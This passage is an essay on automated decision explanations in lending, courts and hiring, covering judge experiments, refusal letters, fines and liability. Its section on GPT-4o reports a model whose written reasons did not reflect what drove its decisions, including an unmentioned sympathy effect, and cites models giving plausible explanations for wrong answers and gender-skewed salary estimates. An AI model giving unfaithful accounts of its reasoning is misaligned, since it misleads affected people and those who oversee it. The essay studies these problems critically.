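Professional judges may do something similar. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supported an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes without directing his help specifically towards them.

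The researchers gave half of the judges an earlier ruling that favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half one that favoured overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The differences between the defendants were meant to be legally irrelevant.

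The earlier ruling had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the sympathetic defendant's, and the two rates differed by 45 per cent. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which discussed the earlier ruling and other legal and policy points. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report that 91 law students, by contrast, responded to the law but not to sympathy.

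The experiment involved only 31 judges and one case. The earlier ruling was also not binding, so a judge could properly reject it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) add that remorse might be relevant, since a judge could take it as evidence of the defendant's intent. The experiment is good evidence that something about the defendants influenced the judges as a group, but it can't show which judges were influenced.

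### The same case with a language model

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running it 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and earlier ruling. The model followed the earlier ruling more than the judges did, and sympathy had no significant effect. It cited precedent in 99 per cent of its written reasons, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. In this version of the experiment, its reasons fitted its behaviour fairly well.

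The model's reasons matched its decisions less well when the instructions changed. Posner and Saran told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no effect, and the effect of the earlier ruling disappeared, although the model cited precedent in 89 per cent of its reasons. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy did have an effect, but the model never mentioned it. It agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges tended to do the opposite.

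In another test, the researchers told the model to apply different philosophies of judging to the case with the sympathetic defendant, where an earlier ruling favoured conviction. It upheld the conviction every time but changed its reasons to fit the philosophy. It gave a legalistic argument when told to decide as a formalist, who sticks to legal rules, and argued that the conviction had good consequences when told to decide as a realist, who also considers social consequences. A reader could therefore learn more from its reasons about the instructions than about what would have changed the result.

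GPT-4o could not process the full court documents, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the longest ones. The summaries may have left out subtle signs of the defendant's character. Posner and Saran later tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at different randomness settings. Four of the eight tests with full documents showed a sympathy effect, one of them in reverse. The GPT-4o result is therefore weak evidence that language models in general are unaffected by sympathy.

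### Whether a human's reasons are worth more

One reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that people's reasons can bind them later, even if those reasons are rationalisations. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that someone who gives a reason typically states a rule broader than the decision. A judge who upholds one conviction because the law doesn't require specific direction will find it awkward to require it in the next case. But if a separate program writes a reason for a credit model's refusal, that reason doesn't change how the model scores the next applicant.

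This reply works best for courts that publish their judgments. It is much weaker for loan officers, because hardly anyone compares the letters they send. The judges in the experiment also seem to have felt free to disregard another court's reasoning. A lender could commit to treating later applicants according to the reasons it has already given, but it would have to overrule or change its model when the model conflicted with those reasons.

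Lawyers can also cross-examine people, which helps in an employment dispute, where the manager who dismissed someone may have to give evidence. It is much less useful against judges and senior officials. In the census case, the US Supreme Court had put Ross's deposition on hold, and the lower court found that internal documents were enough to expose the pretext. Cross-examination also catches liars more reliably than it catches people who are sincerely wrong about themselves, like those who chose the stockings.

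Questioning a language model only produces another self-explanation, but a tester can rerun the case with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes. In this respect a model is easier to examine than a witness, but only for someone with access to it, which the people affected by the decision usually lack.

The strongest reply is that automation can repeat one error across many cases. If one loan officer misunderstands the income of self-employed people, an applicant can try another. A model can make the same mistake about every self-employed applicant, and letter-writing software can give the same false reason in thousands of letters. Posner and Saran point out that human judges differ in their experience and philosophy, whereas GPT-4o's answers to the same case differ only by chance.

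But people can share errors too, as the judges' response to sympathy suggests. Variety also has drawbacks. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Replacing the judges with a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, partly because many judges also considered how serious the alleged crime was. An error in a single model is also easier to detect and correct than the same error in hundreds of people.

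Zerilli and colleagues have a good argument against anyone who rejects a model for being partly opaque but trusts an equally opaque official, but it doesn't excuse false reasons. Courts treat bias in judges as a fault even though they can't always detect it. It is fair to expect a lender to check its model's reasons if it can do so by rerunning the application, even though nobody could expect this of a judge.

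### From a true reason to a good one

Selbst and Barocas pointed out that even the real reason for a decision may not be a good one, and that readers often judge it by intuition without noticing. "Serious delinquency" sounds like a proper reason to refuse credit, while "age of automobile" sounds arbitrary. These impressions don't show whether either factor predicts default or whether the lender may lawfully use it.

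A rationalisation can be hard to detect because someone who composes a reason after the decision can choose a factor that readers already accept. Readers may then believe that reason even if it is false, while questioning a true reason that seems strange.

Selbst and Barocas would also ask for an explanation of how the developers built the model, because this can show why it has the rules it does. For example, the developers might have records of why they included the age of an applicant's car as a factor and how they tested that factor. If they made these records before the applicant applied, they can't have invented them to defend the decision to refuse her. But the records justify using the factor in general, so the lender would still have to show that it mattered in her case.

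### What giving reasons is supposed to achieve

A reason may be useful even if it doesn't fully justify a decision. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Hofit Wasserman Rozen, Niva Elkin-Koren and Ran Gilad-Bachrach identify four purposes of giving reasons in law and ask whether explanations of AI systems can serve each purpose for the people affected.

The first purpose of a duty to explain is to improve the decision. Officials who know that they must defend a decision tend to decide more slowly and carefully, and may avoid decisions that they can't defend. A model doesn't respond to this pressure, and an explanation produced afterwards comes too late to affect its output. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that the duty might influence the people who design the model, but expect the effect to be small. They may underestimate it in lending, where notice laws have probably encouraged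 banks to keep their models simple.

Reasons also help people exercise their right to a fair procedure, including the right to challenge a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that current methods give clues rather than explanations. An expert may be able to use a clue to find the cause of a problem, but most people would need someone to interpret it. This criticism is fair for most feature attributions, but it doesn't apply to a correct counterfactual that leads someone to an error in her file.

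Another purpose of giving reasons is to respect people as able to think and act for themselves. A decision-maker who gives reasons treats the affected person as someone who deserves an answer. Giving reasons is also part of how a human decision-maker takes responsibility. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity, though they leave the philosophical question open. A lender's employee could still show this respect by checking a machine's explanation and taking responsibility for it.

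Finally, reasons make people more willing to accept a decision and the authority behind it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the danger is that machine explanations can do this very well, perhaps better than human ones. They cite research in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong or nonsensical answers. In other research, people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification with no real information.

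A false reason can therefore lead people to accept a decision as effectively as a true one, while making the decision harder for them to challenge. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do affected people more harm than good, though they acknowledge they don't offer an alternative. Their conclusion is most convincing where nobody checks the explanation against the model.

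## Harm to affected people and liability for wrong reasons

A wrong reason for a refusal harms the applicant through what she does, or fails to do, because she believes it. It doesn't cause the refusal itself. To measure the harm, a researcher would need to know what she would have done if given the true reason, and such evidence is scarce. Some of the steps from a false reason to a loss are documented, while others are inferred from how lenders, models and people behave.

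### From a wrong reason to a loss

Some explanations of credit refusals may lead people to make efforts that probably won't change the decision, according to vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Its report *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025) quotes a payment company's message to a customer whose instalment purchase it had refused. The company wrote that there could be several reasons, and advised the customer not to miss payments, and to take some items out of the basket and try again if the total was too high. The wasted effort is inferred from such messages rather than documented.

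Reapplying can also leave an applicant worse off. In the Wells Fargo example, recent credit inquiries counted against the applicant, and a new application would normally add another.

A false reason can also stop someone from finding a mistake in her file, and such mistakes can last for years. In a 2022 case, the Berlin data protection authority found that a credit agency had stored 27 false addresses and 13 false dates of birth for one person for more than two years. According to *Credit agency*, an entry in the Enforcement Tracker database of fines, the agency corrected them only after the person asked what data it held.

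*Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (institut für finanzdienstleistungen, 2024) reports an estimate by banks and online retailers that about 6 per cent of credit refusals in Germany are unjustified. A vzbv survey suggests that about 900,000 adults there had an application refused within two years. If both figures cover the same kinds of refusal, lenders turned down roughly 54,000 of these people without good reason, though not always because of wrong data. Presumably, some of them received a reason that pointed away from the error and stopped looking, so they wouldn't know they had anything to report.

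There is better evidence that people struggle to challenge a decision when they get no reason at all. One person told vzbv that a machine had refused their credit card application, although they had a regular income and no debts. The applicant asked for a personal review, and the bank refused again without giving reasons. It referred the applicant to a branch, which also refused, and the applicant was then referred back to the bank for details.

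A convincing false reason could harm an applicant more than no reason. She may accept it and not challenge the decision, or she may dispute a correct entry in her file and lose, while the incorrect one remains. This is also an inference, though experiments give it some support.

The best evidence that a wrong reason can hide discrimination comes from a settlement with Earnest, an American student lender. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that staff chose the reasons for refusal letters from a menu that, at various times, omitted some educational factors, including this one. An applicant whose college had counted against her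 could therefore have received a letter citing a different reason. Earnest denies the allegations. Even if they are true, the claim that such letters kept anyone from suing is an inference.

Finally, a wrong reason can persuade a human reviewer to approve a bad output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a judge who uses a model that predicts reoffending. The model predicts a low risk, but the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important factors, and the judge rejects a plea agreement because of the explanation. Martens and colleagues call for research into how often each kind of harm occurs and how serious it is.

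### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales. People given an explanation rated their confidence that the process was reliable at 4.22, compared with 2.82 for those given none. Their emotional trust was also higher, at 3.60 compared with 2.72.

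The average intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who received no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. A general description of the system therefore reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation, although no one can tell from such a description whether her own case was decided correctly. The researchers attribute much of the effect to people's sense that the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

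Trust is justified if people have good grounds for it, so an explanation should make them trust sound decisions more and unsound ones less. If it raises trust in both, some of that trust is misplaced. The Dublin experiment can't show whether people's trust was justified, because the decision was imaginary and nobody could say whether an appeal should have succeeded. Fewer appeals would be good if people gave up only the hopeless ones. But there is little reason to expect that, because a false explanation can also make people feel respected.

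The experiment measured intentions, and people might act differently after a real judgment. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

Reasons with no content can work too, at least when little is at stake. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed without hearing a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies. When the request was larger, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard this empty reason or none at all, and 42 per cent agreed when they heard the real one. People seem to examine a reason more closely when more is at stake for them, so someone refused a mortgage may be less likely to accept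 an empty one.

Closer scrutiny doesn't help much if the reason is specific but wrong. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people with legal training different explanations of a bail model that used race and gender. The participants objected to the use of those factors, yet they were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation replaced race and gender with acceptable factors correlated with them.

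In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published the experiment most relevant to human reviewers. People worked with an AI system to judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. When the system explained its recommendations, people accepted them more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Their final answers were no more accurate than when the system showed only its recommendations and confidence levels.

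Even an improvement in overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

The officer's record is slightly better with explanations, but she catches fewer of the machine's mistakes. If the wrong recommendations are all refusals, three more people are refused a loan they should have got.

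### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites an audit by Balagopalan and colleagues of simple models built to explain more complicated ones. The audit used data from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice, and found that the explanations matched the original models substantially more closely for some protected groups than for others.

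An average score can hide such a gap. Suppose an explanation method reproduces 95 per cent of a lender's decisions overall, and 97 per cent of its decisions about a majority group that makes up nine tenths of applicants. The method then reproduces only 77 per cent of decisions about everyone else. A lender that checks only the average would not notice that the minority gets wrong reasons almost eight times as often as the majority.

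Two studies from 2026 looked at how language models word their reasons. Veldanda gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, 80 pairs of cases from hiring, medicine, credit and law. The cases in each pair differed only in a cue such as the person's name, and the prompt stated the decision, so the model only had to explain it. The explanations within a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, and by 13.5 words in the median pair. They also differed in tone, hedging and readability. The differences were statistically significant on all eight measures.

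These results are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. Veldanda tested whether the typical size of the differences was greater than zero, ignoring their direction. Two texts about two people will nearly always differ by a few words, so the test could give a significant result even if neither group got worse explanations overall. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much of the variation is ordinary. When Veldanda did look at direction, different groups were at a disadvantage in different ways. The study also didn't check whether the explanations were correct or whether people noticed the differences.

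Veldanda told two of the models either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain with equal detail and respect. These instructions reduced only one of the differences, the gap in how much the explanation changed when the model had to defend the opposite decision, which fell by 78 to 95 per cent. They had no significant effect on differences in style.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used a larger and better controlled design. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same across the twelve. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version and wrote a short recommendation.

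The recommendations described the women as warmer and used fewer words about drive and decisiveness for them. But the researchers had put similar words in the résumés, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men, and the recommendations mostly reflected those words. The candidate's name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect on the wording. Race had a less consistent effect across models than gender did.

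Every model, however, gave the man's version a higher average salary estimate, by between 1 and 3 per cent. Even when the two versions of 300 résumés had the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Someone who searched the recommendations for biased language could therefore miss a bias in the salaries. This resembles the unverbalised biases described earlier, although a short recommendation isn't presented as a full list of what affected the salary.

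### Was the reason false, missing or too vague?

Few official cases concern a reason that was false. Most are about people who got no proper reason at all.

| Case | Problem with the reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin, 2023 | Too vague | €300,000 fine, final and paid |
| Unnamed financial company, Hamburg, 2025 | Missing or inadequate | €492,000 fine, accepted |
| Uber, Netherlands, 2026 | Missing information about automated decisions | €824.99 million fine, under appeal |
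| Earnest, Massachusetts, 2025 | Allegedly false in some letters and too vague in others | $2.5 million settlement, allegations denied |

In the Berlin case, a bank's algorithm refused an online card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit record. When he asked why, the bank sent only general information about its scoring process, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023). Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, which names the bank, adds that this made it harder for him to challenge the refusal. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". The bank has paid the fine, according to dpa's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024), published on the city's official website.

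Hamburg's case was similar but involved several customers. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by the city's data protection authority, says that a company's automated system refused them cards despite their good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company didn't meet its duties to inform them. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. The authority did not allege that any reason was false.

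Uber drivers had already taken the company to court in the Netherlands. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, with little more than symbolic human involvement, and ordered it to explain those decisions. The reason was too vague because the drivers knew that Uber suspected fraud but not why.

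The fine of August 2026 came from a separate complaint about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that 171 French drivers complained. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had sometimes removed them permanently for low ratings. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, notes that drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. An earlier fine of €10 million, in December 2023, was also for failing to inform drivers.

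Uber disputes the findings. In a Reuters report on Euronext's website, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Most of the case is about whether a human took part in the decisions, so the size of the fine is weak evidence of how regulators would punish a false explanation.

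Of these cases, only Earnest involves an allegation of false reasons. When employees refused an application, they chose up to three reasons from a menu. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, they allegedly chose a different one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application "without insight as to why". In the state's view, the resulting letters broke federal credit law and prevented applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness.

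Even this case doesn't prove a mismatch between a letter and a model. Earnest settled without admitting anything, so no court examined the evidence, and the settlement doesn't compare individual letters with the model's calculations. The alleged cause, an incomplete menu, was also much simpler than the problems with Shapley values. The Massachusetts Attorney General's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), gives more prominence to the discrimination claims.

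In Europe, the Dun & Bradstreet dispute comes closest to liability for wrong reasons, because the score that the bureau disclosed was inconsistent with the refusal. But the Austrian court found that the bureau had provided inadequate information.

### Why false reasons seldom come to light

People can tell when a reason is missing or vague, so they complain about it. In vzbv's survey, 40 per cent of people refused credit said they got no reason, and 24 per cent said they got one they couldn't follow. This group had only 101 people, so the 40 per cent figure could be about ten percentage points too high or too low. The same survey couldn't measure false reasons, because respondents wouldn't know they had been given one.

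Regulators who act on complaints will therefore see mostly missing and vague reasons. To prove that a stated reason is false, they need the applicant's data, the version of the model that assessed her, and the letter she received. They also need a test of faithfulness that the lender can't easily dispute. Massachusetts investigators had internal messages and knew what Earnest's menus had contained. The settlement requires Earnest to record each application's inputs and predictions and how it used the predictions, and to keep records of its automated decisions for four years. Without such records, a lender may be unable to check the reasons in an old letter even if it wants to.

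The small number of cases is thus weak evidence that false reasons are rare, and no evidence that they are common. Nobody has published an audit that compares a large sample of real refusal letters with the models behind them.

### When the decision-maker is liable

The decision-maker faces the greatest legal risk, because it usually has the duty to explain. Under the GDPR, a company that violates people's rights to information can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An affected person can also claim compensation for financial loss or distress, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that she must prove that the violation harmed her. The company isn't liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm, but this will be hard to prove if it chose the software that produced the explanation.

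In the United States, an applicant can sue a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages and her lawyer's fees. Regulation B excuses an inaccurate notice if it results from an "inadvertent error", which can include a calculation error or a computer malfunction. But the lender must show that the error was unintentional and that it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. A lender that never compared its explanations with its model would struggle to show this. The excuse would also be unlikely to apply if an employee knowingly picked a wrong reason from a menu because the real one was missing.

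States can also act. Massachusetts treated violations of the federal credit rules as violations of its own consumer protection law. The state's claim about default rates at colleges relied partly on the effects test that the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B, but its claim about inaccurate letters did not.

Contract law is less useful to a refused applicant, who usually has no contract with the lender. An existing cardholder has a contract with the card issuer, and an Uber driver has one with Uber, so either might argue that giving a false reason breached it. German law also imposes duties on people negotiating a contract, so an applicant might recover money she spent because of a false statement, though applying these duties to a refusal letter would be new.

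In tort law, the applicant would have to prove that the reason was false, that the lender was at fault, and that she lost money by relying on it. The loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. For example, if a false reason keeps her from finding an error and she borrows $10,000 elsewhere for three years at 9 per cent interest instead of 6, she pays about $500 more. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss.

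A different argument in tort concerns the choice of model. A professional who relies on a model has to use reasonable care, and an explanation can help her notice when the model is wrong. If two models are equally accurate, choosing the one that cannot be explained may be negligent. If the opaque model is more accurate, choosing it is reasonable only if its benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes that nobody will notice. This argument is strongest for doctors, who clearly owe their patients a duty of care. It is much less certain that a lender owes one to a rejected applicant.

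### When a supplier is liable

A company that supplies a score can itself be liable. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling brought credit bureaus under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The regional court in Bremen has since ordered SCHUFA to pay €1,000 to a man who couldn't rent a home or get insurance because of his score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. That case was about unlawful scoring, not a false explanation.

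American credit law divides responsibility differently, requiring credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate and holding lenders responsible for the reasons in their letters. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If other courts accept that theory, a supplier could be liable for a biased model even when the employer sent the rejection.

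New European rules on defective products won't help most applicants. They cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss is enough for a claim.

The vendor of an explanation tool is the party least likely to be liable to the affected person, who has probably never heard of it. Under the GDPR, a vendor that only processes data on a lender's behalf is liable to her only if it ignores the lender's lawful instructions or breaches the regulation's duties for processors. Supplying an inaccurate method doesn't necessarily do either. In English negligence law, she would generally have to show that the vendor had taken on responsibility towards her for the explanation's content.

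The lender is better placed to sue if the vendor promised accurate explanations in their contract. The vendor could reply that the lender had chosen an unsuitable reference group or set up the tool badly. Blattner and Spiess's finding that results depend heavily on how people use these tools would support that defence. Martens and colleagues would put more of the burden on developers by requiring them to tell regulators in advance about the risks of their explanations.

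## Proposed ways to close the gap

Lawsuits and fines deal only with false reasons that somebody has discovered, and few people discover them. Other proposals are meant to prevent false reasons, make them easier to catch, or make affected people depend on them less.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin proposes that people stop using black boxes for important decisions. If a lender uses a model that people can read, the model is its own explanation, so there is no second account that could misdescribe it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a law school that admits anyone whose entrance test score divided by 100, plus half their grade average, exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a perfect 4.0 average can work out that she needs more than 150 on the test.

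The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. They are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. Rudin replies that when many models perform about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. Babic and Cohen cite a three-rule model that predicted reoffending in a Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system.

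Studies of credit data give mixed results. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses loans from the American platform Lending Club to test an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses Taiwanese data to test a hybrid that adds a gradient-boosted correction to an ordinary scorecard.

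| Data | Logistic regression | Alternative | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.674 (EBM) | 0.669 |
| Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.776 (hybrid) | 0.775 |

On the American data, readability did not reduce accuracy, though the differences in accuracy are small and Schwartz and colleagues did little to optimise the models. On the Taiwanese data, logistic regression was clearly less accurate, and the hybrid made up the difference only by adding a part that nobody can easily read.

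A lender also can't be sure in advance which readable model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone defaults, no method consistently performed best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which one would.

Black-box models are also improving, so older comparisons may understate how much predictive performance a lender gives up by choosing a readable model. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tests models pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial, that can predict default from a lender's past cases without further training. Two of these models did much worse than many alternatives, but the paper also cites earlier work in which another, TabPFNv2, beat gradient boosting on a wide range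 of smaller datasets, not only credit data.

With a hybrid, some people get a more readable decision than others. Kanziga and colleagues measure this as follows:

Readable share = scorecard estimate / (scorecard estimate + size of the correction)

A decision counts as opaque here if this share is below 0.7. In data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, opaque decisions were 32 percentage points more common for people with at most primary education than for those with more schooling, and 18 points more common for rural people than for urban ones.

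These gaps may not carry over to lending, because the model predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan. The formula also contributes to the gaps. A correction of 0.1 leaves a readable share of 0.8 if the scorecard's estimate is 0.4, but only 0.5 if the estimate is 0.1. A smaller correction was therefore enough to put people in the opaque group if the scorecard rated them as unlikely to have an account. In lending, the estimate is the chance of default, so the formula would tend to rate decisions about risky applicants as more readable.

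The best objection to Rudin's proposal is that a readable rule may still be unjustified. When Schwartz and colleagues let their EBM combine pairs of features, it rated people with high salaries and small loans as more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The researchers could see this on a graph, but someone still had to judge that the rule made no sense. They also found that all the pairs together improved one measure of accuracy by only 0.4 per cent, so a lender could drop them.

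Even with an interpretable model, the lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice affects which reasons go into the denial letter.

### Checking a letter against the model

A lender that keeps a complicated model could test its letters before sending them. Shanklin and colleagues showed that testing an explanation for accuracy requires first choosing what to compare, so the lender would have to declare which test it uses and why. It would then change the factors named in the letter and run the model again. This would deal with the mismatch between the letter and the model.

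Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25 per cent, and an applicant's estimate is 31 per cent. The lender's draft letter to her gives two reasons, her income and her length of employment. The lender has declared that it will replace her value for each with the typical value among people who narrowly passed, because the letter should explain why she did not pass.

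| What the tester changes | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | Refused |
| Income | 27% | Refused |
| Length of employment | 31% | Refused |
| Income and length of employment | 27% | Refused |
| Card balances (not in the letter) | 23% | Approved |

Income counted against the applicant, but length of employment made no difference, either alone or together with income. Her card balances mattered more than either, and changing them would have got her the loan, so the draft leaves out a principal reason. Before rewriting it, the tester should try the other pairs of factors, since some matter only in combination. The tester should also repeat the runs with a different replacement value to see whether the result depends on that choice.

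The tests take little computing. With 20 factors, testing every factor and every pair takes 210 extra runs. The lender also has to keep each applicant's data and the version of the model that assessed her. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) describe a legal complication in Europe. Data protection law limits firms to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, so a firm that collected data to train a model might not be allowed to use the same data for explanations. They point out, however, that when the Bayreuth court ordered a credit bureau to calculate scores with individual items left out, it assumed that such calculations are lawful.

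Most of the evidence for testing explanations shows that untested ones are unreliable. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, conclude that most current methods don't guarantee a correct explanation. They suggest using several methods, because agreement between them can indicate that the explanation is correct. But they note that there is no established way to proceed when the methods disagree, and no consensus on how to evaluate explanations.

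A lender could exploit this by declaring an easy test, such as one that checks only whether the named factors had some effect. That test would miss the card balances. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum test that covers omitted factors.

### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

Many firms would probably prefer a list of methods that satisfy the law. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer something close to this. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, then decided which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, they averaged three scores, for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP came first:

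(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

Anchors was second with 0.68. A firm could easily use a list like this to avoid weak methods such as LIME, which scored lowest for stability.

However, the ratings are judgements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They tested whether the ranking would change if the law required each property more or less strictly, but not whether it would change if the ratings were different. SHAP's lead depends on its full marks for naming only inputs that matter and for naming all of them. The college example, in which SHAP ranked irrelevant inputs above the decisive one, is evidence against both marks. If SHAP got 3 out of 5 on both, its total would be 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

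Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove legal compliance. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation largely by whether it would help someone exercise their rights. The study had only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, but it suggests that a firm can't show compliance just by picking the top-ranked method.

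### Letting the applicant ask the questions

A tested letter can be accurate and still leave out what a particular person needs to know. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote propose that people affected by a decision should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. They, rather than the firm, would then choose which explanations they get. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether he would have got an interview with a better personality test result, and then whether he would have got one if he were of a different race.

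A person affected by an automated decision shouldn't need to use her questions to find mistakes in her data, because the firm can show her its record and then rerun the model with any corrections. For everything else, she may not know what to ask. If one input out of 20 was decisive and she has five questions, random guesses will find it only one time in four. Huang and Grote suggest publishing which features matter most on average and providing case workers, who could recognise a useful fact in someone's history, much as a doctor knows to ask a patient with headaches about recent changes in her life.

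Case workers would be the largest expense. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is reasonable, and they haven't tested the scheme they argue for.

One objection is that someone with enough answers could rebuild the model or work out private information about other people. The number of questions therefore has to be limited, but a limit for each person may not be enough. If 10,000 refused applicants pooled five answers each, a competitor would have 50,000 examples to learn from. The firm could reduce the risk by answering only "approved" or "refused", without giving the score.

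Another objection is that people who know what counts will game the system. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people can do this more easily. How serious the problem is depends on the factor. Someone who pays off her cards to get a loan probably becomes a safer borrower, while someone who rewords her job title does not. A lender worried about applicants rewording their job titles should ask whether its model ought to use them. Gaming also matters less when someone contests a past decision, because she can't change what was true on the day she applied.

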